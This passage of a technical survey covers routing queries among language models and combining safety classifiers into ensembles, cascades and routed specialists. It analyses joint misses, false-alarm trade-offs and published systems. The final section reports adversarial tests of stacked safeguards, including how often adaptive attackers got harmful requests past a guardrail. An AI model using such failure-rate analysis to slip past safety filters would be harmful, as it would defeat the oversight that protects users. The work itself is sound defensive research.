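| GraphRouter | 70.29 | 10% |
| EmbedLLM | 71.24 | 14% |
| MODEL-SAT | 71.88 | 16% |
| Avengers | 71.94 | 17% |
| Best model for each dataset, chosen with hindsight | 73.10 | 22% |
| Perfect selector | 91.64 | 100% |

The best router beats the best single model by almost four points but remains nearly 20 points below the perfect selector. Knowing the best model for each dataset would add only another 1.2 points, so topic alone, at least at this level of detail, can't explain most of the remaining gap. Because the best router was chosen from ten methods by its test results, some of its gain may be luck, but probably not all of it, since several methods score within about a point of each other.

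*LLMRouterBench* reports that several recent methods, including commercial routers, don't reliably beat a simple baseline. It finds little benefit from using a different embedding model or a much larger pool of models. It attributes the remaining gap to routers failing to pick the models that can answer a query, even though the pool contains them.

*The Routing Plateau* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern with 21 routers on five benchmarks. The five best methods differed by only 0.22 points on average. Even the best combinations of router and encoder were 10.6 to 29.4 points less accurate than the perfect selector. kNN came within 0.4 points of the best method on every benchmark, so more elaborate predictors gained little from the same text. The choice of encoder also made little difference, even among six of very different sizes.

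One of their benchmarks, Nine-by-30k, shows how joint failures and bad choices both contribute to a router's errors. The best methods were right on 68.4% of queries. At least one of the nine models was right on 82.7%, so β was 17.3%, and the other 14.3 points were queries where the router chose a wrong model although a right one was available. (Some of the apparent joint failures may be grading errors.)

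The bad choices were concentrated on queries that few models could answer. Lu and colleagues call a query on this benchmark hard if at most three of the nine models got it right. On average, twelve routers chose a wrong model on 66% of the hard queries that some model could answer, compared with 7% of the easier ones. A random choice would have been wrong on at least 67% of these hard queries. The hard queries were 14% of the total but accounted for 65% of the gap.

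Lu and colleagues conclude that routers mostly learn which models are strong overall, not which model will be right on a particular query. The routers' preference for strong models on hard queries supports this. But some of this pattern would appear with any router, because a query usually counts as hard only if several strong models failed on it. Even a router that makes the best possible use of a query's text could do badly on queries selected by looking at the models' answers.

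A lack of training data is at most a small part of the problem. Lu and colleagues increased the training set for the nine models from 23,027 queries to 302,371, used larger encoders and fine-tuned them for routing. Together, these changes improved eight routers by an average of 1.24 points and at most 2.13. Lu and colleagues suggest that further progress may require a different signal, such as the beginning of a model's answer, which would show how it is approaching the query.

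The differences between these studies help explain why some routers gain several points and Chen's gained almost nothing. *LLMRouterBench* combines 21 datasets, and a question's wording often reveals which one it comes from. A router can then learn which model does best on each dataset and use that on test questions from the same sources. The benchmark's best model scores only 68, so there are many errors to correct. Chen used 15 models and a smaller range of tasks. If one model in such a pool is best on nearly every topic, knowing the topic helps little. A company whose traffic contains distinct kinds of work and whose models have different strengths should expect results closer to those in *LLMRouterBench*, while one with a single dominant model would probably do better to use it for everything.

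### Luck in the perfect selector

A language model can give different answers to the same question on different attempts, so some of the gap between routers and the perfect selector is due to chance. Suppose two models each have a 50% chance of answering any question correctly, with independent errors. If each answers every question once, the perfect selector scores 75% on average, because at least one model is right on that share of questions. But no router that uses only the question can average more than 50%, because both models are equally likely to be right on every question. With ten such models, the perfect selector would average 99.9% and the router would still average 50%.

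If a router must choose a model in advance, its accuracy ceiling should be calculated from each model's probability of answering the question correctly. *What Does a Routing Oracle Measure Under Stochastic Decoding?* (2026) studies the problem using 30 recorded answers per question from each of eleven models. Averaging each model's scores on a question before choosing among models removes most, but not all, of the luck. An average of 30 right-or-wrong results can have a standard error of up to nine percentage points, so the highest of eleven averages is still likely to be somewhat too high.

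Lu and colleagues checked for this kind of luck by having the models on Nine-by-30k answer each question ten times and using the majority result. The perfect selector's accuracy fell only from 82.7% to 81.7%, so about 93% of its lead over the best router remained. This suggests that most of the gap on this benchmark comes from real differences between models. The check is inexact because it counts a model that is right six times out of ten as right, although a router that chose it would get a wrong answer 40% of the time.

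*The Capability Frontier* (2026) also corrects the perfect selector for this bias. After the correction, the best choice of model for each query would still make 54% fewer errors on average than the best single model, or could match that model's quality at 85% lower cost. If a free and perfect judge could choose after seeing the answers, the reduction in errors would be 66% with one attempt and 82% with ten. These figures are all ceilings, not results from a working router. The judge's figures are higher because it sees the answers, which no amount of information about the query can fully replace when the answers vary by chance.

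### Guarantees for a router that sees only the input

A developer who replaces an expensive model with a cheap one on some inputs may want a limit on how often this makes the result worse. Uddin and colleagues propose such a limit for a router that chooses a model before either one runs. The router uses a simple classifier, called a gate, to score how likely the cheap model is to be adequate on an input. The cheap model is adequate if its error exceeds the expensive model's by no more than a chosen tolerance.

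To set the threshold, the developer runs both models on a separate calibration set. For each possible threshold, the developer counts the inputs that would go to the cheap model and how many of those it would answer inadequately. The Clopper-Pearson method then gives an upper limit on the true share of inadequate answers. The router uses the lowest threshold at which this limit meets the target.

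Whether any threshold can meet the target depends on how well the gate separates adequate inputs from inadequate ones. If the cheap model is inadequate on a share u of all inputs, and the target is a share v of those it receives, the gate must satisfy

pass rate for adequate inputs / pass rate for inadequate inputs ≥ u(1 − v) / ((1 − u)v).

If a cheap model is inadequate on 10% of inputs, a target of 5% requires a ratio of 2.1, and a target of 1% requires a ratio of 11. The gate needs to reach this ratio only at the threshold in use, so a gate with a mediocre AUC may still be good enough if its highest scores are reliable.

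Uddin and colleagues claim that the procedure keeps its stated confidence level even though it tries many thresholds on the same data. They appeal to fixed-sequence testing, in which one tests hypotheses in a fixed order and must stop at the first failure. This argument is wrong because their procedure continues after each failure until some threshold passes.

A gate with random scores shows the problem. Suppose the target is 20% and the cheap model is inadequate on 20.1% of inputs, so every threshold misses the target. With 300 calibration inputs and a 90% confidence level, a threshold that selects eleven inputs and one that selects all 300 each pass by luck about 8% of the time. At least one of the two passes about 15% of the time, which already exceeds the permitted 10%, and the procedure also tries all the thresholds in between. A developer can restore the guarantee by choosing a threshold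 on one calibration set and testing only that threshold on another.

The experiments used models that predict numbers, not language models. In the main test, the models predicted the accuracy of neural networks from their settings, across 35 datasets. The large model was a random forest of 1,500 decision trees, and the small model was a single tree. Uddin and colleagues report that the share of inadequate inputs stayed under control, so the flaw may not have mattered much in these tests. At one tolerance, the single tree was adequate on 66% of inputs. The gate had an AUC of only 0.57, but with a target of 20%, the router could still send 24% of inputs to the single tree.

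Even a corrected guarantee would not limit joint failures, because it only compares the cheap model with the expensive one. When answers are either right or wrong and the tolerance is zero, the cheap model is inadequate only if it is wrong and the expensive model is right. If both models would miss a harmful message, the cheap model counts as adequate on it, so a router can meet its target while sending every such message to the cheap model.

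## Ensembles of safety classifiers

Misses and false alarms have different consequences, so a developer of safety classifiers should measure the joint failure rates on harmful and acceptable inputs separately. A developer who combines them into one rate can easily choose the wrong ensemble.

Suppose 5% of messages are harmful, and four classifiers, A, B, C and D, each miss 20% of those and raise a false alarm on 2% of the rest. A and B tend to miss the same messages, while C and D raise the same false alarms.

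| | A and B | C and D |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful messages that both miss | 16% | none |
| Acceptable messages that both flag | none | 2% |
| Pooled error correlation, 5% harmful | 0.25 | 0.64 |
| Pooled error correlation, 50% harmful | 0.69 | −0.02 |

On ordinary traffic, the pooled correlation makes C and D look like the worse pair, even though together they catch every harmful message. On a test set where half the messages are harmful, C and D look like the better pair. The classifiers are the same in both cases, so a pooled correlation from a balanced benchmark is little guide to either kind of error in real traffic.

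Unlabelled votes don't separate joint misses from joint false alarms. Corrada-Emmanuel and colleagues derive an equation for pairs of classifiers that counts joint successes separately for each label. Suppose 500 of 10,000 messages are harmful, two classifiers each miss 50 of them, and both flag the same 420 messages. The equation fixes the total number of joint misses and joint false alarms at 420 − 500 + 50 + 50, or 20. The joint miss rate could be anywhere from zero, if all 20 are false alarms, to 4% of harmful messages, if all 20 are misses.

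How to weigh the miss rate against the false alarm rate depends on how rare harmful messages are. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes classifiers that Google DeepMind built to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their error measure gives a weight of 50 to the false alarm rate on ordinary traffic, 5 to the miss rate, and 2 to the false alarm rate on harmless security questions that resemble attacks. Because these weights apply to rates and ordinary messages vastly outnumber attacks, a single miss can still count for more than a single false alarm. If one message in 10,000 were an attack, one miss would count as much as about 1,000 false alarms on ordinary traffic.

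### Comparing systems at the same false alarm rate

If three classifiers each flag 1% of acceptable messages, the rule "flag if any member flags" will flag between 1% and 3% of them. The figure is 1% if they all flag the same messages and 3% if they never overlap. In the running example, each classifier misses 10% of harmful messages and each pair misses 4% together, so the rule reduces the miss rate from 10% to between 0 and 4%. If one message in 1,000 is harmful, the rule prevents six to ten misses per 100,000 messages and adds at most 1,998 false alarms. At that maximum, the rule is worth using only if a miss is at least about 200 times as bad as a false alarm when it prevents ten misses, or 333 times as bad when it prevents six.

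Most safety classifiers produce a score, and the developer chooses the threshold above which a message is flagged. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms. A fair comparison would therefore let the single classifier flag up to 3% of acceptable messages, the same limit as this ensemble, instead of only 1%.

Suppose each classifier's scores are normally distributed for both harmful and acceptable messages, with the same standard deviation, and harmful messages score 3.6 standard deviations higher on average. A classifier that flags 1% of acceptable messages then misses 10% of harmful ones. We also assume that false alarms are independent between classifiers and that their scores on harmful messages have a correlation of 0.61, which gives the 4% co-error rate.

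| False alarms, each member | Misses, each member | Error correlation on harmful messages | β on harmful messages | False alarms, any member | Misses of one classifier at that false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33% | 18.5% | 0.37 | 5.8% | 1% | 10% |
| 1% | 10% | 0.33 | 2.3% | 3% | 4.2% |
| 3% | 4.2% | 0.27 | 0.6% | 8.7% | 1.2% |

In the middle row, the ensemble misses 2.3%, compared with 10% for a single classifier. Most of this improvement comes from accepting more false alarms, because a single classifier that flagged 3% of acceptable messages would miss only 4.2%. The ensemble still does better in every row, with about half the misses of a single classifier at the same false alarm rate. This advantage depends on the members being equally good. If two of them were much weaker than the third, it might be better to use the third alone with a lower threshold.

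The table also shows that β depends on the classifiers' thresholds. For the same classifiers and messages, it ranges from 0.6% to 5.8%, and even the error correlation changes, so a published β is of little use without the thresholds that produced it.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) follow this principle in most of their comparisons in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, which describes Anthropic's classifiers for stopping its models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. When they compare individual classifiers and pairs, they set each threshold so that the system refuses 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chats, and then count misses on separate harmful data.

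### Combining scores instead of verdicts

Averaging scores, as described earlier, can catch a harmful message that every member narrowly passes. The bell-curve model gives a rough estimate of how much this could help.

Suppose the developer allows false alarms on 1% of acceptable messages. A single classifier then misses 10% of harmful messages, and an ensemble of three that flags a message if any member flags it misses 5.8%. Averaging the three scores and setting one threshold on the average would reduce misses to 0.4%, but that figure is optimistic because it assumes the members' scores on acceptable messages are independent. If those scores are as closely correlated as the scores on harmful messages, averaging misses 3.1% and the any-member rule misses about 5.2%. Averaging does better in both cases, but these calculations assume normally distributed scores, and real gains have been smaller.

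The commercial guardrails in *Poly-Guard* that return only a verdict can vote in an ensemble but can't contribute to an average.

*LLM Safety From Within* (2026) trains a small neural network on held-out data to combine the scores of several SIREN classifiers, each of which detects harmful content from the internal activations of a different language model. The best combination used three models and reached an F1 of 87.7%, compared with 86.7% for the best single classifier. F1 is the harmonic mean of recall and precision (the share of flagged messages that are harmful). This was the best of eleven possible combinations of four models, so part of the one-point gain may be luck. F1 also doesn't hold the false alarm rate fixed, so the gain could come from fewer misses, fewer false alarms or both.

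Cunningham and colleagues found a larger benefit from combining different kinds of classifier. They paired a linear probe, a very simple classifier that uses activations the protected model has already computed, with a separate language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, fine-tuned to recognise harmful exchanges. On about 7,000 exchanges in which testers had tried to obtain dangerous information, a weighted average of the two scores let substantially fewer harmful answers through than either classifier alone. Combining Haiku with a smaller fine-tuned language model helped only modestly. The researchers chose the weights on the test data, which favours the combinations, but equal weights worked almost as well for the probe and Haiku.

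They attribute the difference to rank correlation, which was lower between the probe and Haiku than between the two fine-tuned models. That explanation is reasonable, but rank correlation measures whether two classifiers rank all the exchanges similarly, and misses depend on how they score the few harmful exchanges near or below the threshold. Two classifiers can agree closely overall and still differ on those exchanges.

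### Cascades that escalate suspicious messages

Running several classifiers on every message takes a lot of compute, so developers often use a cascade. In the first cascade that Cunningham and colleagues tested, a small classifier screened every exchange and passed only suspicious ones to a larger classifier, which made the final decision. The system blocked an exchange only if both classifiers flagged it, so an error by either one was enough to let a harmful exchange through, while a false alarm required both to be wrong.

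A first stage of this kind can't reduce misses. If it clears 1% of harmful messages and the second stage alone would miss 5%, the cascade misses between 5% and 6%. The first stage therefore needs a low threshold. Cunningham and colleagues chose one that sent the vast majority of harmful test examples, and about 10% of all traffic, to the second stage. The second stage clears most of these escalations, so they rarely inconvenience users.

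The system escalated only a tenth of the traffic to the large classifier, but the small classifier ran on everything at about a third of the large one's cost. It therefore accounted for 77% of the total cost, which limited the saving. The new system was 5.4 times cheaper than its predecessor, but the updated second-stage classifier alone would have been three times cheaper, so the cascade contributed a factor of about 1.8.

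The final design replaced the small classifier with the linear probe, which takes almost no compute to run. The system escalates about 5.5% of traffic, then decides using a weighted average of the probe's score (55%) and Haiku's (45%). Anthropic ran it on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic for a month without acting on its decisions. It would have refused 0.05% of queries, or about one in 110 of those it escalated. It uses about 3.5% as much compute as Anthropic's earlier system, which combined separate classifiers for inputs and outputs and refused 0.073% of production traffic.

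The newer system plausibly also misses less, but the test counts are too small to prove it. Testers found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the earlier system. At the earlier rate, they would expect to find 3.7 in 198,000 attempts and would have about a 12% chance of finding one or none.

According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI also uses two stages, but its first stage is a light filter that detects high-risk topics and calls a more compute-intensive classifier only for those. Detecting a topic is easier than judging harm, but the filter can still cause a miss on its own if a harmful message doesn't seem to belong to one of the listed topics.

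Kramár and colleagues let the first stage flag messages on its own. Their probe has two thresholds. It clears messages that score below the lower one, flags those above the upper one, and sends the rest to a language model. The probe can therefore catch a message that the language model would have missed, so this cascade can have a lower miss rate than the language model alone. But the probe can also raise false alarms that no other classifier checks.

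| Type of input | Kind of error | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts | False alarm | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless security questions | False alarm | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Short harmful prompts | Miss | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Harmful requests within very long prompts | Miss | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Harmful conversations with several turns | Miss | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Weighted error over all test sets | Both | 2.6% | 2.0% |

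Neither classifier is better throughout, which is what makes a cascade attractive. When the cascade sent about 8% of inputs to Flash, its weighted error was lower than that of either member alone. Sending more inputs to Flash eventually increased the error, because Flash then overruled the probe in cases where the probe was confident and usually right. The error bars were wide and mostly overlapped, so the cost saving is more certain than the improvement in accuracy. (The cascade cost about a fiftieth as much as running Flash on everything.)

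As with any two miss rates, these figures leave the co-error rate open.

### Sending hard cases to a larger guardrail

*SafeRoute* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tests a router, in place of a fixed confidence threshold, to choose between two public guardrails from Meta, Llama-Guard-3-1B and the larger Llama-Guard-3-8B. On the WildGuardMix test set, the small model had an F1 of 0.670 and the large one 0.705. A perfect selector that used the large model only when it was right and the small one was wrong would have reached 0.810, using the large model for 5.09% of the items.

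These figures allow an estimate of β, the share of items that both guardrails get wrong. F1 equals 2T/(2T + E), where T is the share of items that are harmful and flagged, and E is the error rate. The perfect selector corrects the small model's errors on 5.09% of the items, so its E is lower by 0.0509. Its T is higher by the share of items that were corrected misses, which could be anywhere from 0 to 5.09%. Solving the F1 equations for the small model and the selector at these two extremes gives a β of between 4.6% and 9.2%, which means the large model repeats between 48% and 64% of the small one's errors. This estimate covers only two related models and mixes misses with false alarms, but it shows that a sizeable share of errors would remain even with perfect routing.

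To train the router, Lee and colleagues labelled each example by whether the large model was right and the small model was wrong. Examples where this happens are rare, so they used a language model to write seven paraphrases of every training example. The router takes the small model's internal state as input, because they expected it to indicate where the small model lacks the information to classify correctly. Using a separate text encoder instead worked much worse.

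The router identified the cases that needed the large model with an average F1 of 0.50 over six datasets, compared with 0.35 for a rule that escalated whenever the small model was uncertain. With IBM's Granite-Guardian-3-8B as the large model, the figures were 0.53 and 0.36. In both experiments, the router scored lower than the uncertainty rule on one dataset, OpenAI's moderation set. The router's overall advantage fits the cascade theory of Jitkrittum and colleagues, since uncertainty in the small model doesn't show whether the large model would do any better.

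An F1 of 0.50 could mean that the router finds half the cases it should escalate and that half its escalations are unnecessary. With this router, the combined system was about as good as Llama-Guard-3-8B and used less compute, but it performed far worse than the perfect selector. Lee and colleagues also tried giving the router information from the large model's internal state, which improved its accuracy but made the system slower than running the large model on everything.

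The router's average loss provably exceeds the perfect selector's by at most M·√p, where p is the probability that the router makes the wrong choice and M measures how much the two guardrails' losses typically differ. The square root makes this limit weak. A system that never used the large model would choose wrongly on only 5.09% of the WildGuardMix items, but the limit would be 0.23M. Even at a p of 1%, it would be 0.10M. The loss also weights misses and false alarms equally, so a developer who cares more about misses would have to train the router with different weights.

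### Sending each message to a specialist

A router can also choose a classifier by the kind of harm. One model may struggle to learn to detect both hateful messages and an AI agent deleting emails without permission, because the two have little in common. Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, using a system called RouteGuard and a benchmark called GuardZoo.

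GuardZoo contains 32,460 conversations from nine existing datasets, about half of them unsafe, with labels for 15 categories of harm. Three commercial language models first labelled every conversation. They agreed completely on 20,133, and human annotators decided the remaining 12,327. If all three models missed the same unsafe conversation, it could therefore be labelled safe, and a guardrail that also missed it would be scored as correct.

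RouteGuard has five specialists, which cover agent safety, cybersecurity, physical harm, non-violent misconduct and social risks such as hate speech. Each is a fine-tuned copy of Qwen3Guard-0.6B, a small public guardrail. The router is another fine-tuned Qwen3Guard, with 0.6, 4 or 8 billion parameters. It reads the conversation and names every relevant domain, so one conversation can go to several specialists. It can also name no domain, which Mo and colleagues call the null route. The system reports every violation the selected specialists find. If they find no violations, or the router selected no specialists, it labels the conversation safe.

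Mo and colleagues compared RouteGuard with nine guardrails as released, eight that they fine-tuned on the same data, and four existing kinds of router that used the same specialists. They trained on seven of the sources, then tested on unseen conversations from those sources and on the two held-out sources. In the table, category F1 measures how well a system identifies the types of harm in unsafe conversations.

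| System | Safe/unsafe accuracy, familiar sources | Category F1, familiar sources | Safe/unsafe accuracy, new sources | Category F1, new sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B as released | 76.14 | 37.50 | – | – |
| Qwen3Guard-4B, fine-tuned | 89.17 | 71.27 | 83.13 | 34.59 |
| Qwen3Guard-8B, fine-tuned | 88.99 | 71.84 | 81.45 | 23.08 |
| LlamaGuard3-8B, fine-tuned | 88.20 | 70.35 | 84.77 | 46.38 |
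| kNN router | 71.33 | 55.41 | 79.53 | 19.34 |
| GraphRouter | 80.06 | 66.74 | 83.90 | 38.78 |
| RouteGuard, 0.6B router | 86.28 | 70.58 | – | – |
| RouteGuard, 4B router | 89.21 | 71.88 | 86.76 | 53.08 |
| RouteGuard, 8B router | 89.19 | 72.21 | 87.09 | 53.00 |

On familiar sources, routing barely improved accuracy in classifying conversations as safe or unsafe. The best version of RouteGuard beat the best single guardrail by 0.04 percentage points, or about two conversations in 5,160. With the smallest router, it was less accurate than a single fine-tuned guardrail of the same size (87.41%). The null route means that the router decides whether most conversations are safe, so accuracy depends mainly on the router, and the specialists mainly help to name the type of harm.

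Specialising helped most for agent safety, where the small specialist had an F1 of 94.4, compared with 80.6 for a general guardrail of the same size. For non-violent misconduct, the specialist was slightly worse. Making the specialists larger improved them little.

The choice of router mattered far more here than in the studies of general language models, where simple kNN came close to the best methods. In Mo and colleagues' tests, a kNN router was 18 points less accurate than RouteGuard, whose router is itself a guardrail with up to 8 billion parameters. The kNN router only looks up similar conversations.

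RouteGuard's advantage was larger on the new sources, but its 8B version missed more unsafe conversations than LlamaGuard3-8B. The two had almost the same F1 for detecting unsafe conversations, 66.3 and 66.1. Together with the accuracy figures, these scores imply that RouteGuard caught about 850 unsafe conversations and LlamaGuard3 about 990, while RouteGuard raised about 300 fewer false alarms. Someone who thinks a miss is more than about twice as bad as a false alarm would prefer LlamaGuard3 on this test. RouteGuard still caught more than twice as many unsafe conversations as the fine-tuned Qwen3Guard-8B, which belongs to the same model family.

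On familiar sources, RouteGuard's errors were mostly false alarms. GuardZoo contains 16,423 unsafe conversations in total, so RouteGuard could have missed at most that many on these sources. The remaining errors imply that it flagged roughly a fifth or more of the acceptable conversations. Many of those conversations come from datasets meant to be difficult, so the rate on everyday traffic should be lower.

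Mo and colleagues also tested how easily RouteGuard could be extended to a new kind of harm. They trained one new specialist, left the others unchanged, and updated the router with a 20% sample from all the domains. This preserved performance on older categories much better than training a single guardrail on each new domain in turn. However, the comparison favours RouteGuard because its router was trained again on old examples, unlike the single guardrail.

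### When the router is wrong

A routed system misses a harmful message if the router fails to choose a suitable specialist, or if it chooses one and that specialist errs. If the router fails on 3% of harmful messages and the right specialist misses 5% of those it receives, the system misses 3% + 97% × 5%, or about 7.9%. If all five specialists checked every message, the system would miss at most 5%, because a miss would require all of them to err.

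The router is therefore a single point of failure. Its worst error is sending an unsafe message to the null route, because no specialist then examines the message and the specialists' accuracy makes no difference. If the router picks the wrong specialist, a classifier at least examines the message, although RouteGuard trains its specialists to ignore harms outside their own domain. Messages with several kinds of harm are somewhat less likely to be missed, because the router needs to recognise only one of the harms. About 35% of the unsafe conversations in GuardZoo contain several kinds of harm.

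An ensemble of specialists can also leave a category uncovered. GuardZoo has a category for terrorism and organised crime, but the published list matching specialists to categories omits it. That may be a mistake in the list, but if no specialist covers the category, the system would catch these messages only when another specialist flagged them for a different reason.

Saving computation is a weak argument for the router in this system, because the five specialists have 0.6 billion parameters each, or 3 billion in total, less than half the size of the 8B router. A better argument is that the router reduces false alarms. Five specialists that each flag 1% of acceptable messages could flag up to 5% between them, and the router prevents many of these false alarms by not calling specialists whose domains are irrelevant. Mo and colleagues don't report results for running all five specialists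 on every message, so we can't tell from their data how many misses the router adds or how many false alarms it prevents. They also don't give an error rate for the null route.

A developer can measure that rate, but has to choose the right denominator. Uddin and colleagues limit the share of bad outcomes among the inputs that a gate sends to the cheaper option. For the null route, this would be the share of unchecked messages that are harmful. If 0.5% of traffic is harmful, a router that sent every message down the null route would meet a 1% target without catching anything. The limit should instead apply to the share of harmful messages that go unchecked. If a developer tested 300 harmful messages and none took the null route, they could be 95% confident that this share is below about 1%.

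Adding a lightweight general guardrail to the null route as a backup would also help, because a harmful message would then have to get past both the router and the backup. If the router sends 3% of harmful messages down the null route and the backup catches half of them, 1.5% get past both. The developer should measure the backup on these misrouted messages, since they are probably harder than average for any guardrail.

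### How often guardrails miss the same messages

A search of the literature found no study that reports how often three or more public guardrail models all miss the same harmful message. Published results usually give only each guardrail's recall and false alarm rate. The data to calculate the joint miss rate probably exist, because *Poly-Guard* ran its 19 guardrails on a common benchmark. Anyone with the individual verdicts could count the harmful inputs that all 19 missed, or that any given three missed.

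*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) is the closest study. It notes that security guides recommend stacking safeguards, although nobody had measured whether they fail on different inputs. Alotaibi and Ahmed placed seven safeguards around each of two open language models. These included an 8-billion-parameter guardrail, two probes, two filters based on prompt wording, and a system prompt that encourages refusal. They tested the safeguards with 100 harmful requests and an adversary that adapted its prompts to them.

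A β measured on ordinary traffic is too optimistic when an adversary chooses inputs to defeat the ensemble. Alotaibi and Ahmed separate three questions about such an adversary: whether the same harmful requests can get past two safeguards when the adversary writes a new prompt for each safeguard, whether a single prompt gets past both (measured by the co-error rate), and what gets past the complete system when the adversary works against all of it. None of the three answers determines the others, so safeguards that look vulnerable to the same requests may still catch each other's misses.

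For the question about requests, the study compared each pair's correlation with a baseline of 0.62, the correlation between two runs of the same test without any safeguard. Those runs were correlated because some requests are harder to obtain answers to than others. None of the 21 pairs exceeded the baseline by more than 0.026, which is far less than the uncertainty in the measurements. The difficulty of the requests explained 71% of the association among pairs that didn't include the guardrail. This looks like the shared difficulty in the software experiments, but the intervals are too wide to rule out that some pairs also share specific weaknesses.

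The guardrail provided most of the protection, reducing the adversary's success rate from 74% to 3%. Five of the other six safeguards made no clear difference. But the guardrail let through 19% of attempts by a second kind of adversary that needed far fewer resources. A developer who had seen only the first result would have greatly overestimated the guardrail's effectiveness.

Combining measurements of the individual safeguards also poorly predicted how the complete system would perform. In every comparison precise enough to judge, more harmful requests got through than predicted. The system also refused 83% of acceptable test prompts, compared with a predicted 60%. One possible reason is that some safeguards change the prompt before it reaches the next one. Alotaibi and Ahmed had set four of the seven safeguards so that each blocked only 1% of a collection of ordinary instructions, but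 many of the acceptable test prompts were deliberately similar to harmful ones. A developer therefore has to test the assembled system and include acceptable messages like those its users send.
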